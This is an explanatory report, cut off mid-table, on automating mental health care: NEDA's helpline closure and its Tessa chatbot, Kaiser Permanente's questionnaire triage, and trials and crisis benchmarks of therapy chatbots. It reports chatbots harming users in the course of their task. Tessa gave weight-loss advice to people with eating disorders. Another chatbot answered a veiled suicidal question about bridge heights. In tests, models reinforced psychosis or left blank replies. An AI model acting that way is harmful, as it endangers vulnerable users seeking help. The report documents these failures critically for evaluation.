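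NEDA had good reasons to change its helpline, which could not keep up with demand. By NEDA's account, the helpline failed to respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and people could wait 6 to 11 days for a reply to a message. Lauren Smolar, a NEDA vice president, called such waits unacceptable and said the volunteers had no crisis training. Managers also told volunteers that NEDA now counted as a mandated reporter, with a legal duty to report dangers such as child abuse, and that this had raised its insurance premiums.

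The staff were burning out under the same pressure but wanted a different remedy. In the summer of 2022 they petitioned managers for adequate staffing, continuing training and chances of promotion. Around Thanksgiving they asked NEDA to recognize their union, and it refused. They petitioned for a union election on 4 January 2023, according to the federal labour board's record, NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023). When the votes were counted on 17 March, four of the five eligible workers had voted for the union and none against. On 27 March the staff notified NEDA that the result was official. Four days later, NEDA told them they would lose their jobs in June.

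### From the layoff notice to the chatbot's removal

On the call of 31 March, NEDA's board chair, Geoff Craddock, told staff that the helpline would wind down, "with a transition to Tessa" expected around 1 June. NEDA emailed volunteers the same day to announce a pivot to AI-assisted technology. It invited volunteers to stay on in other roles, including testing the chatbot.

Tessa had been available on NEDA's website since February 2022, so NEDA had offered the chatbot alongside the helpline for more than a year. When the helpline closed, the chatbot became a substitute for it. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, asked why NEDA could not keep both, with the chatbot screening users around the clock and people talking with them.

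When NPR broadcast the story on 24 May, the phone line had already shut and callers heard a recording. The online chat was due to end on 1 June. Reporters from Gizmodo and Vice each told Tessa that they hated their body, and it did not reply. Vice's test was for its article *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*. A NEDA spokesperson told Gizmodo that the chatbot "can't go off script".

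A few days later, over the Memorial Day weekend, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Tessa soon gave her weight-loss tips, including a daily calorie deficit to aim for. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* adds that Tessa recommended calipers for measuring body fat and suggested where to buy them. Such tips are common in diet leaflets, but a focus on losing weight can make an eating disorder worse.

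Maxwell posted about the conversation online. She said NEDA officials at first called her account a lie, then deleted the post after she sent them screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar answers from Tessa. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, but still closed the helpline two days later as planned.

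### How a scripted chatbot began to write its own answers

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis and C. Barr Taylor of Stanford led the team that developed Tessa, with a grant from NEDA in 2018. Tessa ran on the software platform of X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. Tessa delivered a course called Body Positive, with an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, critical comments and the ideal of thinness. It sent a prewritten message, the user typed a reply, and the software picked the next prewritten message, partly by classifying the reply as positive, negative or unsure.

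Tessa could not compose its own sentences, so it could not invent diet advice, but it could easily miss the meaning of what someone wrote. When it asked users to set a small goal for healthy eating, one replied that they would not eat, and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. The researchers replaced the praise with neutral thanks, but the new message still did not address the user's plan to starve. A volunteer who had recovered from anorexia would probably have noticed it.

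The researchers found such failures by reading transcripts. Over six months they reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, which took at most 60 hours. They also switched off several of the platform's general functions because these kept interrupting the course. Chan and colleagues advised anyone running a chatbot to keep reviewing transcripts even after finishing the program, because a later change could introduce new problems.

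Cass made such a change in 2022. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" had included an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI. The software could now write new messages instead of choosing prewritten ones. Maxwell had asked an open question outside the scope of the course, the kind such a feature is meant to answer. The trial did not test these answers, because its results were published in December 2021, before the upgrade.

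Calling the earlier version "rule-based" is a simplification. Chan and colleagues described it as a hybrid because the platform used AI to judge the tone of replies, and *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that it was never truly rule-based. It matters more whether a system chooses prewritten text or writes its own, because a reviewer can read every message in a script before anyone uses it but can't read every answer a generative system might write.

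### What the trial measured

The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), recruited 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, randomly assigned them to the chatbot or a waiting list, and followed them for six months. It mainly tested whether the chatbot reduced two risk factors: worry about weight and shape, and acceptance of thinness as an ideal.

Worry about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months, which is a small effect. If the changes in scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the women on the waiting list improved less than the average woman in the chatbot group. The trial found no difference between the groups in acceptance of the thin ideal, depression or anxiety. Overall eating disorder symptoms fell more in the chatbot group at three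 months, but the difference was no longer significant at six.

The most promising result was that, at six months, the odds of still being free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). For example, if 80 of every 100 women on the waiting list had stayed free of one, the figure for the chatbot group would be nearly 90. That would be a considerable benefit from a cheap program that anyone can use on a phone, though the researchers said only that the chatbot may reduce the number of new cases.

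None of this tells us whether Tessa could do the helpline's work.

| | Tessa in the research | The helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Young women at risk, with an average age of 21 in the trial | People already ill, people worried about someone else, and children as young as 11 |
| Task | Teach a short course on body image and eating | Give information, find treatment and listen |
| Course of the conversation | Set in advance by the script | Led by what the person needed |
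| Emergencies | Certain keywords set off a crisis module | Paid staff monitored them and could take over |

The ages in the table come from *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, which summarizes the trial, and from the volunteers' accounts to NPR. Chan and colleagues limited their screened group to women between 18 and 30 and excluded those who appeared to have an eating disorder already. They gave the excluded women details of other sources of help, including NEDA's helpline. So the researchers relied on the helpline to serve the people for whom Tessa was unsuitable.

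Another limitation is that the trial compared Tessa only with a waiting list. Women on the list received no program, so the trial showed that Tessa was better than nothing, but not how it compared with a person. The only evidence on that question comes from an older online version of the same course, which, according to Chan and colleagues, worked better when a human moderator guided and encouraged users. They automated the course because moderators cost too much for a program meant to reach large numbers of people. That is a reasonable argument for automating prevention where no human service exists.

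NEDA nevertheless cited this research when reporters asked about the closure, telling Vice that 375 of 700 women had rated Tessa 100% helpful. Those ratings don't show whether a body-image course would help a suicidal child. Testing Tessa as a replacement would have required a trial among people who contacted the helpline, comparing how many found treatment through each service and how many emergencies each missed. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) has since tested a different scripted chatbot on people waiting for eating disorder treatment, who are much more like the helpline's users.

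### Four accounts of what happened

NEDA, Cass, the researchers and the former staff disagree about who changed Tessa, whether it was a replacement, and why the helpline closed.

NEDA first said, in a statement to Cheddar, that the chatbot had given diet advice because someone had "hacked" it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that Cass had added the generative feature without NEDA's knowledge or approval. Rauws replied that NEDA's contract covered the change. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had scripted every response because AI was not ready for people with eating disorders.

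Earlier complaints about Tessa make the failure less surprising. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots of messages from Tessa urging her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. NEDA passed them on, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws said it had been part of the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer early in 2023, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA knew of a problem with generated text before Maxwell's conversation. The three organizations involved in Tessa could not give an agreed account of what messages it could send.

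NEDA changed its account of whether Tessa was replacing the helpline. In the March email, Thompson described "the changes from the Helpline to Tessa" as an evolution. By late May, NEDA was telling reporters that Tessa was "NOT a replacement for the Helpline" and had never been a substitute for treatment. On 7 June, Thompson said that people had conflated two separate decisions and that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

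Fitzsimmons-Craft agreed that Tessa was "an entirely different service". The description fits what Tessa could do, but it makes the closure harder to defend. Either NEDA replaced the helpline with a chatbot that nobody had tested for the job, or it closed its only direct service with no replacement of its own and had to rely on other organizations to help the people who had used it.

Harper and her colleagues called the closure union busting. NEDA denied any connection with the union and pointed to demand, waiting times and legal risk. Labour board (NLRB) records show that the union alleged NEDA had unlawfully dismissed the workers and refused to bargain. They also show that the board approved the withdrawal of a second charge on 31 May 2023. The four-day gap is suspicious, but the overload was real and predated the union, so NEDA could have had both motives. More staff and better training,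 which the workers had requested, might have reduced some of the risks NEDA cited, though at a cost.

### What NEDA offers now

The human helpline has not returned. In October 2026 the "Get Help" menu on NEDA's website offered a screening questionnaire, a treatment finder and advice on helping someone else. NEDA reports that more than 110,000 people completed the questionnaire in 2024 and that the organization connected 1.6 million people with information and resources. The website therefore reaches more people than the helpline did, but filling in a questionnaire is different from talking to someone.

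NEDA refers people who want to talk to someone to other organizations. By April 2025, its *Get Help* page listed the helplines of three other groups: ANAD, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, and the Diabulimia Helpline, which serves people with both diabetes and an eating disorder. It also listed F.E.A.S.T., which supports parents and carers, and two general crisis services, the 988 lifeline and Crisis Text Line.

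Some callers may get better help than before. The Alliance staffs its line with licensed therapists, according to Mental Health America's *National Alliance for Eating Disorders*, whereas NEDA relied mainly on volunteers. ANAD's *Eating Disorders Helpline* offers emotional support as well as referrals. Both lines keep weekday hours, as NEDA's phone line did. NEDA's list of numbers shows where it directed people, but it is unclear how many of the nearly 70,000 requests a year now go to these organizations, or how many people gave up seeking help.

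Some people may still be calling NEDA's old helpline number. NAMI, one of the country's main mental health charities, still listed it as a source of support in October 2025, in *How can I get help/support for an eating disorder?* The Steinberg Institute's *National Eating Disorders Association Hotline* still listed it in August 2026, more than three years after NEDA stopped answering calls.

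## Kaiser Permanente: automated triage and fewer triage clinicians

Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit based in Oakland, California, insures its members and employs many of the clinicians who treat them. Its therapists say that since 2023 clerical staff and an online questionnaire have taken over much of its mental health triage in Northern California. Unlike NEDA, which announced its helpline's closing date in advance, Kaiser has announced no closure. The region's therapists serve an estimated 4.6 million patients (Insurance Journal, 2026), so even a low error rate in triage could affect many people.

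### From a therapist's call to a questionnaire

The most detailed description of the old and new systems is in a complaint to state and federal regulators from the therapists' union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, dated 20 July 2026 (NUHW, 2026). Kaiser disagrees with the union's characterization but has confirmed that clerical staff make appointments and that members can use the online tool, which it calls E-Visit.

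| | Phone, until the change in January 2024 | Phone, since January 2024 | Online, since late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks the questions | A licensed therapist | A clerical worker with a script | No one; the member fills in a form |
| Usual length | 10 to 15 minutes | Under 3 minutes | Up to 15 multiple-choice questions |
| What determines the next step | The therapist's judgement | An algorithm | An algorithm |
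| Question about suicide | Yes | Yes | No |
| First contact with a licensed clinician | During the call | At the first appointment, or sooner if the answers suggest danger | At the first appointment, if the member books one |

In the old system, a therapist took a brief history, made a preliminary diagnosis, and decided whether the caller needed the emergency room, an urgent appointment within 48 hours, or a routine one within ten business days. The therapist could also notice a caller's tone of voice or ask a parent whether a child's sleep had changed. New triage clinicians spent four weeks observing an experienced colleague, and NUHW says they generally needed a year to become fully competent.

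Clerical staff, who generally need only a high school diploma, now put callers through to a licensed clinician if their answers suggest a risk of suicide or violence. Other callers get an appointment at Kaiser or a referral to an outside company.

A member who uses the website picks "Anxiety and Depression" from a list of symptoms. Kaiser states on the first page that the tool is only for non-urgent problems, and asks anyone with thoughts of self-harm, extreme mood changes or psychotic symptoms to phone instead. NUHW objects that people with psychosis may not recognize their symptoms. The tool makes a recommendation within seconds of the member's last answer, but the first appointment may be two weeks away, and a member who accepts a self-care app instead may never see a clinician.

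### What the questionnaire recommends

The questions come from two standard screening questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. They ask how often a person has had a symptom, such as poor appetite or trouble relaxing, in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Kaiser uses all seven anxiety questions and eight of the nine depression questions, leaving out the one about thoughts of death or self-harm.

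NUHW's complaint includes screenshots from four uses of the tool between April and June 2026, each with a different level of symptoms.

| Symptoms | Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | What the tool offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 1 | Stress management, self-care apps or classes, with the option of contacting the local clinic |
| Mild | 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, an outside company |
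| Moderate | 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| Severe | 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, another outside company, or therapy at Kaiser |

The tool offered therapy to everyone with at least mild symptoms, so it automated the decision about care but not the care itself. Someone with mild anxiety may be better off getting a link to a therapist that evening than waiting on the phone.

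The severe case is more worrying. Scores of 24 and 21 mean the person gave the worst possible answer to all 15 questions. The tool showed two booking links but not how soon the first appointment would be. NUHW points out that such a patient may need emergency care or an appointment within 48 hours. In the minimal case, the questionnaire ended after four questions, so a person who plays down their low mood and worry at the start may not be asked about sleep and appetite.

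It is unclear whether E-Visit contains any AI. A rule that adds up the answers and looks up the total in a table could have produced all four results without it. Kaiser denies that the tool uses AI to diagnose anyone, decide on treatment or judge whether care is medically necessary, but its spokesperson gave CalMatters no further details of the technology (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026). However, Becker's Behavioral Health's *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands* reports that Kaiser has said it uses AI to screen patients.

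If the automated triage is only a scoring rule, Kaiser could check every possible result before anyone used it, as reviewers could with Tessa's original script. But a scoring rule has no way to clarify what someone meant by an answer.

Kaiser does use an AI tool, Abridge, to record appointments and draft clinical notes (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Supervisors Hold Hearing on Kaiser’s Push to Expand AI Use*). Kaiser says it asks patients for consent and keeps recordings for no more than 14 days. Some clinicians say they feel pressure to use Abridge to keep up with growing caseloads. The therapist is still in the room, though, so the tool supplements human care.

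### Whether the new triage breaks California law

NUHW cites two main provisions of California's Health and Safety Code. One defines triage as an assessment by a physician, a registered nurse or another qualified health professional, and requires health plans to offer it by phone at all hours. Unlicensed staff may ask questions on a professional's behalf but may not use the answers to decide when a patient needs to be seen. If NUHW has described the phone calls correctly, Kaiser has a serious problem, because clerical staff are booking patients based on their answers without a clinician's review.

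The other provision covers software that health plans use to review whether requested care is medically necessary. Such software must not replace a clinician's decision-making or deny, delay or modify care. The law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so NUHW doesn't have to prove that E-Visit is AI. But it must show that recommending an app or virtual therapy counts as a decision about medical necessity, which Kaiser denies. NUHW argues that it does, because members need a referral from Kaiser to get covered therapy.

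Kaiser's main defence is that E-Visit adds a way to get care, and that every screen shows a number members can call to reach a live person. That defence depends on who answers the phone, and NUHW (2025) had accused Kaiser in an earlier complaint of illegally assigning phone triage to untrained clerical staff. Kaiser told KQED (*‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*) that it trains these staff to pass emergencies to clinicians. It also says that therapists and union representatives had a say in developing E-Visit.

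Kaiser's public description of E-Visit does not match the screenshots. In a December 2025 article on its website, Kaiser wrote that a health care professional reviews the answers and that members get a reply within four hours. The article covers E-Visits for about 30 health concerns and may be accurate for most of them. A clinician may also read the mental health answers later, but none could have reviewed them in the few seconds before a recommendation appeared.

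Kaiser could have explained this at a San Francisco Board of Supervisors hearing on 21 July 2026, but it declined to attend and sent a letter saying that AI does not make clinical decisions or replace licensed clinicians. The city had a stake in the answers because it and other local public employers had paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums the year before. Supervisor Rafael Mandelman took Kaiser's absence as a sign that the workers' account was "pretty accurate". The absence is weak evidence of that, because NUHW had filed its complaint only the day before and a company in contract talks has other reasons not to answer questions in public.

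The state's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans, told CalMatters later that month that it was investigating the complaint. It said the details were confidential.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

Therapists say the new triage makes very ill people wait. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist on the union's bargaining committee, told CalMatters that by the time she sees patients, usually about two weeks after triage, their symptoms have become much more severe. Brittany Beard, another Kaiser therapist, made a similar point in NUHW's *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators* (2025). The 2026 complaint says the new system exposes thousands of people a week to serious risk, but it does not describe any individual patient whom the system harmed.

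These accounts are plausible, but a change in which patients reach the therapists could explain part of what they describe. If Kaiser now refers most people with mild problems to outside companies, its own therapists will see a higher proportion of severely ill patients even if nobody's care has got worse. That would not explain why a severely ill person waited two weeks. The same filtering could hide harm, because therapists never meet the people who accept an app and then give up.

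Kaiser's mental health care also had problems when therapists still did the triage, and regulators began looking into them after complaints rose in 2021. In 2023, after the state found serious delays, Kaiser agreed to pay a $50 million fine and invest $150 million. Kaiser has largely blamed its past delays on a shortage of providers. It now says it has spent more than $2 billion since 2020 on expanding mental health care, and that it consistently meets the state's rules on timely access.

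There is better evidence of a problem with suicide risk screening. In February 2025 the state regulator found that Kaiser had not shown enough oversight to ensure that its mental health patients were screened properly. The passage that NUHW quotes concerns Kaiser's quality assurance in general, so it does not show that E-Visit caused the problem. But E-Visit does not fix the problem, because it omits the question about self-harm.

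Kaiser may be able to settle much of this itself, because members' E-Visit answers go into their medical records. It could compare each recommendation with what a therapist found at the first appointment and count how many people needed urgent care. It would also have to contact members who never booked an appointment.

### The dispute over the contract

The contract for about 2,400 Kaiser therapists, social workers and other mental health professionals in Northern California expired on 30 September 2025. Becker's Behavioral Health describes three provisions that Kaiser wants and the clinicians oppose:

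- Kaiser would have full authority over how it uses AI. It has rejected wording under which new technology would support staff therapists and not replace them.
- Kaiser could lay clinicians off when it subcontracts their work, which the old wording prohibited. Those who lost their jobs would get severance pay.
- Kaiser alone could change how it organizes mental health care, without having to work with therapists on the changes.

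Kaiser had accepted similar wording on AI in its Southern California contract. In KALW's *AI use in mental health care centered in Kaiser contract fight* (2026), Marcucci-Morris said that when the union asked whether Kaiser planned to replace therapists, Kaiser's negotiators said they "wanted that flexibility". This is one side's account of a private meeting. Kaiser has denied that it is replacing therapists with AI. Both statements could be true, since a company may have no current plan to replace its staff but still want the option.

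Kaiser offered the union a joint committee on AI instead. Two senior Kaiser managers wrote to staff that the committee would include clinicians and union representatives and give "input and recommendations" (Sims and Smith, 2026, *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation*). The committee would let therapists object to a new tool early but, as described, not block it. NUHW rejected the proposal. Kaiser also offered raises totalling 17.5% over the life of the contract, starting only once the clinicians ratified it.

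The clinicians held a one-day strike on 18 March 2026, and more than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them. Four days of mediation in August ended without an agreement. On 1 September the San Francisco supervisors adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to drop the disputed provisions. As of early September, the two sides had no contract and had scheduled no further mediation. The clinicians had authorized a three-day strike but had not set a date.

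### A team that shrank from nine to three

Harimandir Khalsa joined a team of nine as a triage clinician at Kaiser's medical center in Walnut Creek. Just over three years later, only three triage clinicians were left, and automated tools had taken over some of the work, according to *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026). Khalsa takes almost two dozen triage calls on a typical day. As many as a third are from people who have struggled to get appropriate care, and some say they have been "sent all over the place".

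This is one clinician's account of one team. The numbers alone do not show whether the other six resigned, retired or moved to other jobs, or whether Kaiser tried to replace them. But they are consistent with replacement by attrition, in which an employer leaves posts unfilled when people leave and gives their work to someone or something else. At Khalsa's rate, nine clinicians could take about 200 calls a day and three could take about 70.

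Attrition is easier on staff than a closure, and it leaves some experienced people to catch mistakes. Patients can still reach a triage clinician at Walnut Creek, whereas NEDA's callers heard a recording. A manager who saw the new system failing could also start hiring again before the whole team had gone.

But the questionnaire can begin as an addition to the triage team and gradually replace it, without anyone deciding that it is good enough to do so, as each departure makes the remaining clinicians harder to reach. The health authority in London announced that it would close Friern and Claybury, which gave staff a plan to criticize and researchers a group of patients to follow. When a triage team shrinks one post at a time, there may be no such plan and no list of the patients affected.

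The contract wording would give only partial protection. A ban on layoffs does not require Kaiser to fill vacancies, and a promise not to replace therapists with technology might not prevent Kaiser from replacing them with clerical workers who read from a script.

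## How well AI mental health care is proven

Trials published in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence that chatbots can slightly relieve depression over a few weeks. A proven replacement would also have to work as well as the human service, including for the most severely ill people. The strongest trials don't test that, because they left those people out, compared the AI with a waiting list, or had a professional check what the AI wrote.

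### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College began work in 2019 on Therabot, a generative AI chatbot that holds therapy-like conversations. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Therabot was the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial.

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot Therabot or a waiting list. They recruited the participants through social media advertisements. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours on it in the first four weeks.

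Symptoms of all three conditions improved significantly more in the Therabot group than on the waiting list, at four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions among Therabot users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, since people often volunteer for a trial when they feel at their worst. Comparing against the waiting list corrects for that, but not for the effect of expecting help and getting attention.

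The trial did not cover many of the people a public service has to help. According to its registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, the trial excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

Staff also monitored Therabot's users during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 unsuitable replies, some of which gave medical advice. If about half of the 210 participants had Therabot, that is one safety intervention for every seven users. At the same rate, a service with 70,000 users would need 10,000 interventions. The trial did not test what would happen if a company offered the software without such staff.

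Therabot's developers have not proposed replacing therapists with it. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project with Michael Heinz, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that there was "no replacement for in-person care". He argued for chatbots because therapists are scarce. The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

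The shortage is uneven. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that the typical English talking-therapy service starts treatment 21 days after referral, but that access is much worse in children's services, in severe long-term illness and in poor countries. So part of the shortage is among severely ill people, for whom there is the least evidence that chatbots work.

### Results across many trials

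Reviews that pool many trials find small or moderate benefits for depression and inconsistent ones for anxiety. The four rows below come, in order, from a March 2026 review that SmarterArticles describes; Yesil (2026), *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*; *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*; and *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*. The figures are in standard deviations, and a higher number means chatbot users improved more than the comparison group.

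| Trials in the review | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 39 chatbot trials | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 20 trials of generative AI | 0.21 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Up to 10 trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Up to 4 comparisons among university students | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The 0.21 effect for generative AI is about the size of Tessa's effect on worry about weight and shape. It is uncertain, because a stricter statistical method gave a range that included no effect.

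Most of the trials were also weak. Reviewers judged 35 of the 39 chatbot trials and 14 of the 20 generative AI trials to be at high risk of bias. Participants usually know they are using a chatbot, and they rate their own symptoms. Yesil adds that the generative AI trials reported little about safety and seldom followed people for more than three months.

The student figures come from comparisons with no treatment or very light support. The review found no reliable advantage over other conversational programs, but it had only two such comparisons, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out much.

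### A trial against human therapists

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a more demanding test. The researchers randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups took a nine-week online CBT course based on a self-help book, and the sixth was put on a waiting list. Four of the five also received weekly written feedback on their homework, from either an AI model or one of 13 therapists. The researchers told half of the people who got feedback the truth about who wrote it and deliberately misinformed the other half.

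About three-quarters of participants had expected more help from a human than from AI. But average scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from around 40 to about 28 with AI feedback and about 26 with a therapist's. Neither who wrote the feedback nor who participants believed had written it measurably affected symptoms, adverse effects or the bond they felt with the writer. Some who had unknowingly received AI feedback wrote back that no one had ever understood them so well.

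This is the best evidence so far that AI can do part of a therapist's job, though a fairly narrow part. Every participant followed the same structured course, and a licensed psychologist read each AI reply before it was sent. The psychologist never needed to change one, which is encouraging, but a few months of feedback to people with social anxiety would involve few emergencies. If people improve nearly as much on the course without feedback, we also can't learn much from the similar scores about what a therapist adds.

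The Stockholm trial of AI feedback is registered as a non-inferiority trial (ISRCTN, *PSY-CHAI*). In such a trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new treatment may be and still be acceptable, then test whether the results rule out a bigger shortfall. This is harder than failing to find a difference, because a small trial can miss a real one. The team plans a larger study to test whether AI feedback is fully equivalent. The trial's leader, Per Carlbring, said it had not shown that AI can replace psychologists.

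### What the regulator has cleared

As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review but does not guarantee approval. GAO cites experts who think it is too early to replace professional care with any chatbot. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

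The FDA has cleared a different kind of software for people with serious mental illness. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that adults with schizophrenia can now get a prescription smartphone app for symptoms such as apathy and withdrawal. Software can therefore have a role in treating severe illness, but the FDA cleared this app for use alongside clinician-managed outpatient care, not as a replacement for it.

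### How chatbots fail in a crisis

Most trials are too small to show how a chatbot handles emergencies, so researchers test this separately with invented conversations. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Dangers of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) describes two experiments on five popular therapy chatbots. In the first, the researchers told the chatbots to act as expert therapists, described people with various conditions, and asked questions such as how willing the chatbot would be to work closely with each person. The answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression, and newer models showed as much stigma as older ones.

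Survey answers are weak evidence of how a chatbot would treat a patient. The second experiment tested this more directly by giving the chatbots part of a real therapy transcript, followed by a message that hinted at suicidal thoughts or delusions. In one test, the user said they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were above a certain height. A chatbot called Noni expressed sympathy about the job and then correctly gave the height of a bridge, missing the hint that the user might be suicidal.

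Newer models seem safer when the danger is obvious. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company Mpathic tested six major models in 300 role plays about suicide that 50 clinicians designed. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and approved a list of what a good reply to each should do. Three AI judges then marked replies from 25 models. The AI judges agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

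The typical model was better at avoiding harm than at giving help. It met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless content, but 70% of those for directing people to help and 46% of those for calming the situation. When models met every criterion for recognizing a crisis, 35.3% of their replies still left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. This share ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

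An estimated 2% of the crises that models recognized in DistressBench ended without any route to human help. This estimate combines the share of cases that were incomplete with a review of 200 of those cases by Rein and colleagues, who found that 5.5% offered no route to human help and the rest offered one, though often a generic one. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources, which makes the problem sound worse than it was in DistressBench.

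One model returned a blank reply in 7.5% of conversations, which Rein and colleagues blame on a safety filter. It did this in about a third of the conversations where the user was becoming agitated, but in fewer than 1% of those about planning a suicide. A test that checks only for harmful text would not count these blank replies as failures.

DistressBench is a limited guide to real crises. The conversations were simulations in English, longer replies tended to score higher, and the scores were only weakly linked to clinicians' overall judgement. Model answers written by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the marking criteria and had usually started from an AI draft, so the score doesn't measure how well a crisis counsellor would do with a real caller.

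### Why severely ill users may be at greater risk

The gaps in the trials match Frances's distinction between milder and more severe problems. Frances thinks developers train chatbots mostly on mild anxiety and depression because these are common, provide the most training material and make the biggest market. Unusual, chaotic or quickly changing situations fall outside that training. Frances adds that warnings on the product won't stop the wrong people from using it.

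Frances advises therapists to specialize in severe illness, emergencies, and work with children and older people. That would keep human care where the evidence for AI is weakest, but someone still has to decide which patients need a human therapist. For example, a student who complains of poor sleep and worry may be developing psychosis. Researchers in the Therabot trial screened people before they used the chatbot, but anyone can open a public app.

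Long conversations with ill users may be especially risky. In an extension of DistressBench, testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one AI model. They recorded at least one violation in 18 conversations and reinforcement of psychosis in 10. The testers were trying to make the model fail, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that even a well-built chatbot would have trouble with some patients. The language model behind a chatbot tends to produce the reply that would suit most people who might have written the message. Some psychiatric patients would not understand that reply as most people would. For example, most readers would take "Do everyone a favour, please" as a mild request, but someone with paranoia could take it as an instruction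 to commit suicide.

A patient's own message can cause the same problem. Suppose a man with poorly treated paranoid schizophrenia tells an AI that a cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or hide would be right if the threat were real, but here it confirms his delusion, and he may find it entirely reasonable.

Garcia and colleagues argue that building chatbots to recognize false beliefs would not fully solve the problem, because a chatbot usually cannot tell from a message whether a cartel is chasing someone, and knowing the truth would not settle what to say. A psychiatrist might acknowledge how much the belief matters to the patient, question it, or change the subject. The right choice depends on the patient, and partly on cues that text leaves out. Better instructions and further training could reduce the problem but not eliminate it, so they propose certifying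 chatbots in stages, for particular settings, with approval that can be withdrawn.

The argument rests on invented cases, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Patients can misread a human therapist too, though a therapist in the room may see the patient's expression change. A chatbot with access to the man's medical history might handle the cartel message better than one given only that message. The argument is still a good reason to test chatbots on people with psychosis, though it is weak evidence of what those tests would find.

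### How an average can hide the harm

Suppose 100 people use a service, 90 with mild depression and ten with severe depression. They fill in a questionnaire scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 27 (the worst). The figures below are invented.

| | 90 mild cases | 10 severe cases | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 8 | 18 | 9.0 |
| After the human service | 6 | 13 | 6.7 |
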